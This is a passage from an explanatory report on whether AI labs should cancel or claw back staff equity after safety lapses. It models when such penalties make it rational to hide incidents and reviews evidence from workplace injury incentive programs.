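# Pay Penalties for Safety Lapses and Safe Incident Reporting at AI Labs

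## How pay penalties and just-culture reporting work, and why they conflict

A pay penalty is a rule under which an employer cancels or takes back part of someone's pay after a safety lapse. In incident reporting, staff write down what went wrong, or nearly did, so that the organization can fix the cause. Both have a plausible place at an AI lab, meaning a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable AI models, because a careless decision there could do harm far outside the company. But the two conflict, because staff who expect to lose money over a mistake have a reason to keep quiet about it, and the lab cannot learn from a mistake it doesn't know about.

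### How AI labs pay their staff

AI labs pay a salary and equity, a stake in the company that is often worth far more than the salary. Equity is mainly restricted stock units (RSUs) and options. An RSU is a promise to hand over a share at a later date, and an option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which is profitable if the market price rises above it. Both must vest before the employee owns them outright, usually in steps for as long as the employee stays. The standard startup schedule runs for four years with a one-year "cliff", so nothing vests for twelve months and then the first quarter vests at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI dropped the cliff in December 2025, so its new hires start earning shares from their first day.

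The clearest figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it had to disclose its finances when it went public in 2026. It closed the offering on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, an average of more than $40 million each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) put at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more.

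The company published only totals, so the average is a poor guide to what any one person holds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites the final prospectus as listing about 1.77 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and about 1.03 billion RSUs that had not yet met their continued-service condition. At $83 a share, those unvested RSUs alone are worth about $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee.

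Ordinary pay looks small by comparison. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that compensation costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or close to $1.3 million a year. Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei each have a $1.4 million salary. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each also received about 2.9 million RSUs during 2026, which would be worth roughly $244 million at the offering price.

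*SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows how an option turns into money. Officers of listed US companies file this form when they trade their company's stock, and this one reports a trade by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief. On November 27, Rao bought 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them the same day at about $90 to $92. Rao paid about $1.1 million for the shares and received about $75 million before tax.

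### Malus and clawback

Forfeiture is any loss of pay that an employer imposes after a failure, through either malus or clawback. Under malus, the employer cancels or reduces pay that it has awarded but that has not yet vested or been paid. Under clawback, the employer takes back pay that has already vested or been paid.

Suppose a lab grants an engineer 4,000 RSUs, with 1,000 vesting each year, and the share price stays at $100. After two years she owns $200,000 in shares and has another $200,000 unvested. The lab then discovers that she skipped a required safety test. It cancels half of her unvested units (a $100,000 malus) and demands back a quarter of her vested shares (a $50,000 clawback). She forfeits $150,000 in total.

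Malus is much easier to carry out than a clawback, because the lab just doesn't deliver the shares. A clawback means recovering money from someone who may have sold the shares, paid tax on them and spent the rest. Because malus applies only to shares that haven't been delivered, faster vesting, such as OpenAI's day-one schedule, leaves less pay subject to it at any moment. Only a clawback could recover money from a completed sale like Rao's.

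### Incident reports, near misses and just culture

An internal incident report is a staff member's written account of something that went wrong at work. At an AI lab, for example, an engineer might give an AI agent access to the wrong servers, notice an hour later, and withdraw the access before the agent has done anything. In the report, the engineer explains what happened, why, and what stopped it. A safety team then looks for the cause, such as a confusing default setting, changes it, and warns other teams that use the same tool.

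That example is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are valuable mostly because there are so many of them. If one such slip in 200 ends in harm, a lab that studies only accidents will on average ignore 199 near misses before it has an accident to study. A near miss also shows which safeguard held, which an accident can't show because all of them failed. This argument holds only to the extent that near misses and accidents share causes, and a catastrophic failure of an AI system might happen in a way that no small slip had revealed.

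People who work on AI safety broadly support this kind of reporting. In a survey cited in a 2023 guide to the subject by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, 76% of 51 respondents strongly agreed, and another 20% somewhat agreed, that labs should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to other labs. The question was about reports sent outside the company, but a lab can pass on only what its staff have told it or what its monitoring has caught.

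The same guide quotes a proposal by Shrishak for a shared database of AI near misses, with reports that are voluntary, confidential and quick to file. Confidentiality depends on de-identification, which means removing anything that shows who made the report or who was involved. Shrishak would also give reporters limited immunity, which is a promise to waive some penalties for people who report in time, with stated exceptions. The proposed immunity would cover fines from a regulator, but the penalties at issue inside a lab would include forfeiture.

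Just culture is a policy of punishing reckless or deliberate wrongdoing but not honest error. Reckless conduct means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. At-risk behavior falls between honest error and recklessness, and means taking a shortcut without seeing the danger or while wrongly believing the risk is justified.

In a self-report, a person reports an error or breach in which they had a part. A whistleblower reports the conduct of others or of the company, sometimes to a regulator or the press, and needs a guarantee that the company will not retaliate. A ban on retaliation does little for an engineer who reports her own mistake, because the company may only be applying, even-handedly, a rule that she broke. Many reports are mixed, as when someone reports a failure by a team that included them.

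### Why the two conflict

A useful incident report contains the details that a pay committee would want as evidence. Shrishak argues that confidentiality lets the reporter explain whether something unforeseen happened or a human made a mistake, details that might otherwise go unreported. The safety team can't fix the cause without knowing which step an engineer skipped and what she believed at the time, and the committee needs the same information to decide on a forfeiture.

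Suppose the engineer with $150,000 to lose skipped a test that would have passed anyway. If she reports it, the lab learns that its staff can skip the test without anyone noticing, but she loses pay. If she says nothing, the lab may never find out. Her choice will depend a good deal on the detection probability, the chance that a lapse comes to light even if nobody involved reports it. That chance is often low for near misses, because nobody has been harmed and nobody complains. A lab could add a concealment penalty, an extra penalty for hiding a lapse, but that too applies only if someone discovers the lapse.

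The problem is worse at AI labs because employees have so much pay at stake. A malus of 1% on the average Anthropic employee's unvested RSUs would come to about $160,000. Reporting also mostly benefits other people. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a 2020 paper in which Brundage and colleagues point out that an organization that shares an incident bears the downsides, while everyone who learns from it benefits. An employee who reports an incident is in much the same position.

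The best argument for pay penalties is that staff and executives gain from speed and bear little of the harm that haste might cause. The people who judge whether a model is safe to release hold shares that would probably lose value if the lab held the model back. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed its frontier training by more than a month, and warned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors. The company seems aware that money can distort judgment. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) says that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission. But an interview question is a weak safeguard, since most candidates can guess the answer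 the company wants.

Equity is already a rough penalty for carelessness, because a disaster would sink the share price. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the harm to outsiders has no such limit, and people who have already sold their shares lose nothing on them. Most lapses also never move the share price, and no single engineer's care affects it much. Forfeiture can impose a financial cost on the person who took the risk, and can do so before any disaster.

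The best case against penalties starts from the fact that people do not choose to make honest mistakes. The threat of a fine may make people somewhat more careful, but it cannot deter a slip they do not know they are making. It can, however, affect whether they tell anyone afterwards. Penalties also tend to fall on the person closest to the failure, even when the cause was a bad tool or an impossible deadline someone else set. When several people share the blame, one person's honesty also puts their colleagues' pay at risk, so the whole team has a reason to press its members to keep quiet.

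Much of the disagreement is about which kind of lapse poses the main danger. If it is senior people knowingly cutting corners, the lab loses little information by imposing penalties, because such people were unlikely to report themselves anyway. But penalties do little to deter slips, misunderstandings and shortcuts that seemed harmless, and if these are the main danger, the lab loses the reports it most needs. An AI lab very likely has both problems, which is a reason to doubt that one rule for all lapses could work.

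### Safety-linked pay rules at AI labs in 2026

No AI lab is publicly known to have a forfeiture rule tied to safety. The best evidence concerns Anthropic, whose filings the press covered closely in the autumn of 2026. Gerut writes that the Amodeis' new RSUs vest quarterly over several years as long as the two remain at the company. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the promised units as conditional on continued employment and others as tied to the listing. Neither account mentions a safety condition. Anthropic could still have one, because a forfeiture clause would normally appear in the equity plan or in individual award agreements, which news reports on executive pay seldom cover.

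There is less evidence on other labs. According to Gerut, Elon Musk's two large 2026 share awards at SpaceX, which also develops AI, both depend on the company's market value, and one also depends on a human colony on Mars and the other on data centers in space. The one well-known threat to staff equity at an AI lab was in OpenAI's exit terms, which became public in 2024. It served to stop departing employees from criticizing the company and was unrelated to safety lapses.

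Anthropic writes safety into its structure through control of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect a majority of the directors. Those directors could presumably adopt a rule linking pay to safety.

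A company listed on Nasdaq is subject to one clawback rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 for listed companies. The company must recover performance pay from executives when it corrects its accounts and the executives would have earned less under the corrected figures. A safety failure does not trigger the rule, and the rule does not cover RSUs that vest with time alone.

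Public companies that include AI in executive incentives mostly reward adoption, new capabilities or wider business transformation. Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements (the annual documents in which companies disclose executive pay) from 2026 and found 58 companies, about 2%, with such incentives. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social component of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption, weighted at roughly 5%. A few companies also reward governance. At one of them, an executive's personal goals include setting guidelines for the use of AI and managing its risks. Haggerty did not look for clawbacks, so the count cannot show how many of these companies would take back pay after an AI failure.

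## When a penalty makes it rational to stay silent

No AI lab is known to have a safety forfeiture rule, so there is no record of how staff respond to one. Simple arithmetic still shows when such a rule would give them a reason to keep quiet.

### The reporting decision

Suppose an engineer has broken a safety rule and no one else has noticed. Let F be the pay forfeited for the lapse, p the probability of detection, and C the penalty for concealing it. Let s be the share of F that the lab still charges someone who self-reports, so s is 0 under full immunity and 1 if reporting earns no discount.

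If she reports, she loses sF for certain. If she keeps quiet, she loses F + C when the lapse comes to light and nothing when it doesn't, so silence costs her p(F + C) on average. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

sF < p(F + C).

If an employee would forfeit $1 million for a detected lapse, the chance of detection is 5%, and there is no penalty for concealment, silence costs her $50,000 on average. She will therefore report only if s, the share of the forfeiture she still pays after reporting, is below 5%. Even halving the penalty for people who come forward would not be enough, because she would pay $500,000 to avoid an average loss of $50,000.

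The lab could instead keep the full penalty for everyone and threaten a larger penalty for concealment. With s at 1, C has to exceed F(1 − p)/p, which here is $19 million. Someone caught hiding the lapse would then owe more than $20 million in all, and few people have that much to forfeit. Even at Anthropic, where unvested RSUs average about $16 million per employee, malus alone would not cover that amount for the average holder.

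The result changes when detection is likely. Suppose the breach leaves entries in an access log that a security team reviews, so p is 60%, and the concealment penalty is $1 million. Silence now costs $1.2 million on average, so she does better to report and pay the full $1 million.

With F at $1 million, the break-even points are as follows.

| Detection probability | Staff report if s is below (C = 0) | Staff report if s is below (C = $1 million) | C needed for reports at full penalty |
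|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | over $99 million |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | over $19 million |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | over $4 million |
| 60% | 60% | any share | over $0.67 million |

Most near misses belong near the top of the table, so a lab that wants them reported has to offer almost full immunity. For a well-logged breach, the lab can charge self-reporters a large part of the penalty and still get the report.

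A lab also gives up less deterrence by granting immunity when detection is unlikely. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty from a $1 million fine is $50,000, so waiving the fine gives up only $50,000 of deterrence. With a 60% chance, a full waiver gives up $600,000 of deterrence, even though halving the fine would have been enough to get staff to report.

### Charging what silence would have cost

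*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who can gain by committing a harmful act. An authority examines a fraction p of the population at random, at some cost per examination, and fines those it catches. People commit the act if their gain exceeds p times the fine.

The authority then lets people confess and pay a smaller fine, which they will do if it is no more than p times the full fine. If the authority sets it at exactly p times the full fine, the act costs the same on average as before, so the same people commit it. But they all now confess, so the authority no longer has to spend money examining them.

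In the example with 5% detection, the lab would charge a self-reporter $50,000. An engineer deciding whether to skip a test expects to lose $50,000 whether she later reports it or stays silent, so the discount gives her no extra reason to skip it. Leniency for self-reporters therefore doesn't have to reward bad behavior, but it will if the reduced penalty is less than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

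People who dislike risk should be willing to pay a little more than that, since a certain loss of $50,000 is easier to bear than a small chance of losing $1 million. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes (2008) give a reason to charge less, which is that a company has to pay for the audits that uncover its own violations and so needs a penalty strictly below the expected one to make auditing worthwhile. A lab engineer who has to reconstruct her own mistake and explain it to colleagues is in a similar position.

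Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should also shrink as evidence builds up, from a large one when the police know little to a small one when they already have a strong case. To keep deterrence constant, the discount should be 1 − p of the full penalty, where p is the probability of being caught without confessing. An engineer whose lapse nobody suspects, with a 5% chance of being caught, would get 95% off. The discount would fall to 40% once an internal investigation had raised that chance to 60%.

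In the version of the model with acts of differing severity, the charge for a confessed act rises with the harm, up to a ceiling, and the authority most often examines people who report nothing. A lab following the same logic would audit teams with no incident reports before teams with many. It would also have to guard against mistaken findings. Everyone who did wrong in the model confesses, so the only people left to punish for concealment are innocent people whom an examination has wrongly identified. That is a serious objection to a $19 million concealment penalty at a lab whose logs are incomplete or hard to interpret.

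Kaplow and Shavell thought their analysis also applied inside companies, such as when an employer treats staff more favorably if they admit to drug use or pilferage. But most of the benefit in their model comes from lower enforcement costs. A lab mainly wants to learn from the report, so it has reason to set the penalty for a reported lapse lower than they would and accept some loss of deterrence. It may as well set no penalty for honest mistakes, since penalties hardly deter them.

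### What early warnings cost in care

Employees notice many problems while the work is still going on, and the lab will want to step in. Levitt and Snyder (1997) showed in *Is no news bad news?* that stepping in makes it harder to reward candor without weakening care. In their model, an employer cannot see how hard an employee works and pays according to how the project turns out. Partway through, the employee privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. To hear bad news in time, the employer must pay an employee who gives warning more than one who stays silent and then fails, but less than one who succeeds.

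A warning costs the employer nothing extra if it doesn't change the project's outcome. For example, the employer might license a rival technology as a precaution but let the project run, so the result still gives the same evidence about the employee's effort. If the employer cancels the project, nobody finds out how it would have ended. Careless employees have more projects that look bad, so they collect the payment for warnings more often and lose less money by being careless.

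An invented example using Levitt and Snyder's formulas illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose careful work costs an engineer $10,000 in extra effort. If she is careless, her project's chance of success is drawn at random from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. If she is careful, the chance is the higher of two such draws, which raises the average from 50% to 67%. With no early warning, a $60,000 bonus for success is just enough to make care worthwhile.

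Now the lab wants to cancel every project with less than a 40% chance of success. It has to pay 40% of the success bonus for a warning, because otherwise some engineers with poor projects would stay silent and hope to succeed. But a careless engineer would collect that payment 40% of the time and a careful one only 16% of the time, so the lab has to raise the success bonus to about $92,600 to make care worthwhile again. The payment for a warning is then about $37,000, and the lab's average bonus cost per project rises from $40,000 to nearly $64,000.

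Levitt and Snyder conclude that the employer should promise to let some projects continue even though they will probably lose money. If it cannot make that promise binding, it may do better not to seek warnings at all. That advice suits a company that bears its own losses, but it is hard to accept for an AI training run that might endanger outsiders. There, the lab ought to stop the run and find another way to keep people careful. Monitoring is the obvious alternative, but Levitt and Snyder note that it is harder in research and development than with workers such as bank tellers.

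Rewarding reports of past lapses should cost a lab less than rewarding reports of ongoing ones. If an engineer discloses that she gave an AI agent the wrong access last week, the lab can change the default setting without destroying evidence of how carefully she worked, because the episode is already over.

Most evidence on how leniency affects care comes from companies that pollute. Many US states reduce or waive penalties for companies that audit themselves and report their violations. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic emissions and government inspections across industries and states from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, as did "privilege", a rule that largely prevents regulators from using a company's self-audit as evidence against it. Broader immunity increased pollution, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to companies having less incentive to prevent it.

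States chose their own laws, and the study's controls for fixed differences between states and common trends may not remove every other cause. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a moderate penalty discount encourages disclosure with little loss of care, while a complete one starts to reduce care. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) is more encouraging about leniency. It found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But companies that volunteer may already have decided to improve, and neither study looked at individual employees with their own pay at stake.

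### Paying for what is easy to measure

An employer can reward or penalize only what it can observe, and most careful work is hard to observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argued for a fixed wage instead, because they feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

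The model supports the critics under some conditions. Suppose there are two tasks, only the first is measurable, and the worker doesn't mind risk. The best bonus rate for the first task is then

B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and d is the amount of effort on the second task that the worker drops for each extra unit on the first. If an extra hour of shipping product is worth $300 to a lab, an hour of checking is worth $400, and each hour of shipping displaces half an hour of checking, the lab should reward shipping at $100 an hour. If each hour displaces a full hour of checking, it should not reward shipping at all. The argument depends on people doing some of both tasks without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume and which seems fair for most engineers.

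A lab can count only the lapses that someone reports. If it cuts pay when the count rises, staff can protect their pay by working more carefully or by writing fewer reports, and writing fewer reports is much less work. Investigators have found such under-reporting in industries that paid bonuses for low injury counts. Paying staff for each report, however, encourages them to file trivial ones.

Forfeiture for individual lapses has a less obvious version of the same problem. The lab can penalize only the lapses it can discover and prove, so staff have a reason to take great care over steps that leave a log and less over risks that don't. The most important judgments at an AI lab, such as whether a test was a good one, may be among those that leave no log.

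Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. A lab might get more care by reducing its bonuses for meeting launch dates than by adding a penalty for lapses. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. On that principle, incident reviewers' pay should not depend on how many incidents there are or how quickly the product ships.

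### Where real staff depart from the formula

The inequality depends on four unreliable assumptions: that an engineer knows the odds, cares only about the money in the formula, believes the lab's promises, and knows that she has done something wrong.

Nobody at a lab knows p precisely. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people stay silent because they underestimate the probability or size of the sanction, and others because they have good reason to think their own lapse is unlikely to be detected. The second group is a particular problem for a lab that sets a single discount. Suppose the lab charges self-reporters 15% of the penalty because about one lapse in five comes to light. An engineer whose lapse is in the logs, with a 60% chance of discovery, will report it, but an engineer who puts her chance at 5% because she knows the logs don't cover what she did will not. The lab then hears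 mostly about lapses it had a good chance of finding anyway. To get reports of the others, it has to set the charge low enough for the lapse that is hardest to detect, which means close to zero.

Staff can also lose their jobs, and dismissal usually works like a malus on everything unvested. For an engineer with $16 million of unvested units, a 1% chance that reporting leads to dismissal has an expected cost of $160,000, more than three times the cost of silence in the first example. Immunity from forfeiture would therefore not be enough to persuade her to report. If the lab also dismissed everyone it caught hiding a lapse, a 5% chance of being caught would raise the expected cost of silence to $850,000, including the $1 million forfeiture, and she would do better financially to report. A lab's dismissal policy may affect reporting more than its forfeiture rule does.

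Informal punishment is harder to measure. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers studied had suffered retaliation, and that fear of it was a deterrent in more than 40% of cases. These figures are only a loose guide to what self-reporters fear, because the whistleblowers mostly exposed other people's conduct and the sample leaves out everyone who was too afraid to speak.

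When detection is unlikely, even a little distrust of the lab can make it rational for an engineer to stay silent. Suppose the lab promises full immunity for reporting, but there is a 10% chance that it will break its word. With a $1 million forfeiture at stake, reporting costs her an average of $100,000, while silence costs an average of $50,000 if the chance of detection, p, is 5%. She must be more than 95% sure of the promise before she will report, and in general more than 1 − p sure.

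The promise may have to hold for years until her shares vest, and the executives who made it may have left by then. Some of the danger is also outside the lab's control. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how fear of liability can lead organizations to bury an investigation's findings because they could be evidence of negligence. A company may also win leniency by turning over what its staff have told it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* notes that after a company reports a crime to the authorities, prosecutors may punish the individuals responsible.

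Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a report inside a British hospital trust, where managers decide whether to accept it partly by how many colleagues support it. Colleagues who give supporting evidence invite scrutiny of their own conduct. The more they stand to lose from that scrutiny, the more serious a problem has to be before they will back the report, even when they privately believe it. Protecting the reporter's job does not reduce this risk to witnesses, so it may lead to more reports without managers accepting a larger share of them.

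Ercole therefore proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify. The model is theoretical, but the same problem would arise at a lab that gave immunity to an engineer who reported skipping a test but not to the three people who watched her skip it. She would have to accuse them to explain what happened, and they would have good reason to dispute her account.

Finally, a discount on the penalty cannot get an engineer to report a lapse she doesn't know about. For example, OpenAI did not discover that it had accidentally let automated graders see its models' private reasoning during training until it built a system to scan for the error, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

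### Why immunity needs a penalty behind it

Since penalties discourage candor in so many ways, a lab might be tempted to drop them altogether. But immunity is worth something only to people who would otherwise face a penalty. Reporting takes time and is embarrassing even when it costs no pay. If k is the value an engineer puts on that trouble, she gains from reporting when

(p − s)F + pC > k.

With no penalties, the left side is zero, and a purely self-interested engineer won't report. With a $1 million forfeiture, a 5% chance of detection, full immunity for self-reporters and no concealment penalty, the left side is $50,000. If avoiding the trouble of reporting is worth $10,000 to her, she reports.

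A larger forfeiture can therefore produce more reports or fewer, depending on whether the share charged to self-reporters is below or above the probability of detection. At 5% detection and full immunity, each extra $1 million of forfeiture adds $50,000 to an engineer's financial incentive to report. If the lab charges self-reporters 20%, each extra $1 million reduces that incentive by $150,000. Doubt that the lab will keep its promise of immunity has the same effect as charging a larger share. At 5% detection, an engineer who sees a 10% chance that the lab will break a promise of full immunity becomes less willing to report as the penalty grows.

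Competition authorities use the threat of severe punishment in this way against cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), the modern US policy guarantees amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first company that confesses. That gives each member a reason to confess before another does. A lapse at a lab is also more likely to be detected when several people know about it. If each of four colleagues has an independent 10% chance of reporting a lapse, the chance that at least one will report it is 34%. But amnesty for only the first person to confess would work badly at a lab, which needs the rest of the team to help explain what went wrong.

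A lab could also set F at zero for a given kind of lapse and keep only the concealment penalty. With C at $1 million and p at 5%, silence still costs $50,000 on average, while reporting costs nothing. But someone could then plan a dangerous shortcut, report it afterwards and lose no pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbor that limits this risk for companies. It would reduce penalties for those that promptly disclose and correct violations found through systematic audits, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

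Some engineers will report a fault without any threat of a penalty because they want it fixed. In the formula, their k is negative. Suppose one of them would give up $20,000 to see a fault corrected. With no penalties in place, she reports it. Now suppose the lab introduces a $1 million forfeiture, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that her immunity will fail if she reports and a 5% chance that the fault will be detected if she stays silent. Her expected loss from the forfeiture is $100,000 if she reports and $50,000 if she doesn't. The $50,000 difference is more than the $20,000 she would give up to see the fault corrected, so she stays silent.

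## What happened where pay was tied to incidents

Factories, building sites, hospitals and listed companies have tied money to their records of injuries, errors or misstated accounts. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether people hide problems that cost them pay. When recorded incidents fall after a penalty or bonus is introduced, the count alone cannot show whether fewer incidents happened or people reported fewer of them, and most of the evidence has this weakness.

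### Why report counts do not measure safety

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a lab has 100 incidents a year and staff report half of them. The lab introduces a penalty, and incidents fall to 80, but staff now report only a quarter. Reports drop from 50 to 20, which looks like a 60% improvement. Incidents have fallen by only 20%, and the number that go unreported has risen from 50 to 60.

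Comparisons between teams can mislead in the same way. In *Learning From Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the units with the best leadership and teamwork to make the fewest errors, but they had the highest rates of detected errors. The rates differed about tenfold between units. Edmondson attributed this to staff in the well-run units being more willing to talk about mistakes, so investigators heard about more of them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. The units he found most open about mistakes tended to have the highest detected rates.

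Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors had occurred, so the study cannot prove that the open units were safer. But a hospital that had cut pay in the units with the most recorded errors would probably have punished its best managers. Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. Danish air traffic controllers filed many more reports after a law protected them, and Dutch controllers filed fewer after a prosecution, though the danger of flying had presumably not changed much in either country.

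A low injury count can also make a workplace look safer than it is. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. An independent panel later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This doesn't prove that the bonuses contributed to the explosion. Even a complete count of injuries such as cuts and falls would have revealed little about the risk of an explosion.

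### Workplace injuries

Employers reward safety in two main ways. What GAO calls rate-based programs give workers a bonus or prize for having few reported injuries, such as $100 for a year without one. Behavior-based programs reward actions like reporting a near miss or suggesting a safety improvement. GAO estimated from a 2010 survey that 22% of US manufacturers had rate-based programs and 14% had behavior-based ones. Demerit systems, which discipline workers for unsafe practices, were much more common, at 69%.

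Some of the pressure for low numbers comes from customers. Manufacturers that did contract work were more likely to have a rate-based program if customers had asked for their injury rates before signing (38%, compared with 13% of the rest).

GAO found little research on whether safety incentive programs suppress injury reports. Of 26 workplace safety studies published from 2001 to 2011, six evaluated incentive programs, and only two of those looked at reporting. One studied rate-based programs and the other behavior-based ones, and neither found an effect. But both relied on workers' perceptions of reporting, which may differ from actual reporting. Three of the other studies found that injury rates fell under incentive programs, but did not establish how much of the drop came from fewer injuries and how much from less reporting. Only one of the three examined the two kinds of program separately,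 and it found an improvement only with the behavior-based kind.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials. Several thought that rate-based programs discourage reporting, especially when an injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is large, or when a whole team loses its bonus if one person is hurt. Some also explained that proof is scarce because researchers usually cannot see workers' medical records, so they can't identify people who were hurt but didn't report it.

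One way around this is to ask workers directly. In *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed and interviewed workers doing similar tasks at three industrial facilities, along with managers and health and safety staff. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, yet more than 85% had work-related symptoms. Many of those symptoms may have been too mild to report, but 30% of the workers had lost time or worked under restrictions because of their ailment. On those numbers, at least five out of six people with a problem that serious had not reported it.

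The workers gave several reasons for not reporting injuries, including fear of reprisal, a belief that pain was a normal part of the job, and managers who had ignored earlier reports. Managers wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries. Pransky and colleagues concluded that safety incentives had an indirect but significant negative influence on reporting. They acknowledged that a firm answer would require data from similar workplaces without incentives or from before the incentives began, and they had neither.

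*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed apprentice carpenters who worked on many different sites, which made this kind of comparison possible. At three union training programs in and around St. Louis and Chicago, 1,020 apprentices, or 85% of those approached, answered an anonymous questionnaire. They indicated which of eight policies applied on their current site and how often injuries there were reported. About 47% said injuries were reported always or most of the time, and 31% said rarely or never.

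The table shows how that first figure varied with the policies on a site. The percentages come from the counts in the paper.

| Policy on the current site | Injuries usually reported, sites with the policy | Injuries usually reported, other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, or threats of it, for getting injured | 24% | 48% |
| Discipline for failing to report an injury | 48% | 46% |
| Rewards for individuals without injuries | 56% | 45% |
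| Rewards for crews with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 47% | 47% |
| Safety coaching on risky behavior | 53% | 45% |

Injury reporting was about half as common where employers punished injured workers, and workers there were also much less likely to feel they could safely report an injury. Only 70 respondents worked under such a policy, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A bigger worry is that the same person answered both questions, and an apprentice who distrusts an employer may be more likely to perceive both threats and hidden injuries.

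By contrast, apprentices on sites with prizes for individuals or crews reported more openness, which several experts who spoke to GAO would not have expected. The prizes may not be the cause, because sites with reward programs also tended to have safety coaching, and companies that organize both may take safety more seriously. Lipscomb and colleagues caution that the study shows only associations, and that the weak results for rewards are not evidence that rewards had no effect on reporting. One apprentice wrote that prizes were the only thing that worked, because people then tried harder to be safe, but another described the attitude on a site with crew bonuses as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

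Discipline for failing to report, the closest thing in the study to a concealment penalty, made no visible difference (second row of the table). Lipscomb and colleagues suggest that such a rule might fail because a safety officer may want reports while a foreman still wants to fire anyone who gets hurt. In the written comments, people repeatedly raised the fear of losing work, but few mentioned prizes. Several apprentices described layoffs that came weeks or months after an injury, when the connection was hard to prove.

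A large building project in Colorado, described in the same paper, is the best evidence that rewards can be combined with honest reporting. The project rewarded both workers and supervisors for having few injuries, but it also provided a lot of training, removed hazards where it could, and penalized people for not reporting. It recorded many minor injuries and few serious ones, which would be hard to explain if workers had been hiding injuries to earn rewards.

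US regulators have moved between suspicion and conditional acceptance of rate-based programs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses employers' injury records to choose which sites to inspect, so under-reporting can lead it to inspect the wrong ones. In 2011 it barred rate-based programs at companies in its main voluntary scheme, whose members are exempt from routine inspections. In 2016 it adopted a rule against retaliation for reporting work-related injuries. When explaining the rule, OSHA suggested that incentive programs were generally suspect, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) recounts.

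OSHA softened that position two years later. In *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, Stille (2018) told the agency's regional offices that an employer may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to ensure that people feel free to report. A written promise of no retaliation may not be enough, particularly when someone who reports would lose a substantial reward. Examples of helpful measures in the memo include paying people to identify unsafe conditions, training everyone in their reporting rights, and having a way to measure whether staff are willing to report. Programs that reward near-miss reports are always allowed.

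The memo also advises that an employer using drug tests to investigate an accident should test everyone whose conduct could have contributed, not only those who reported injuries. The same principle would suit a lab deciding whose conduct to examine after an incident, because otherwise the person who reported it would be the only one under scrutiny.

### Hospital errors

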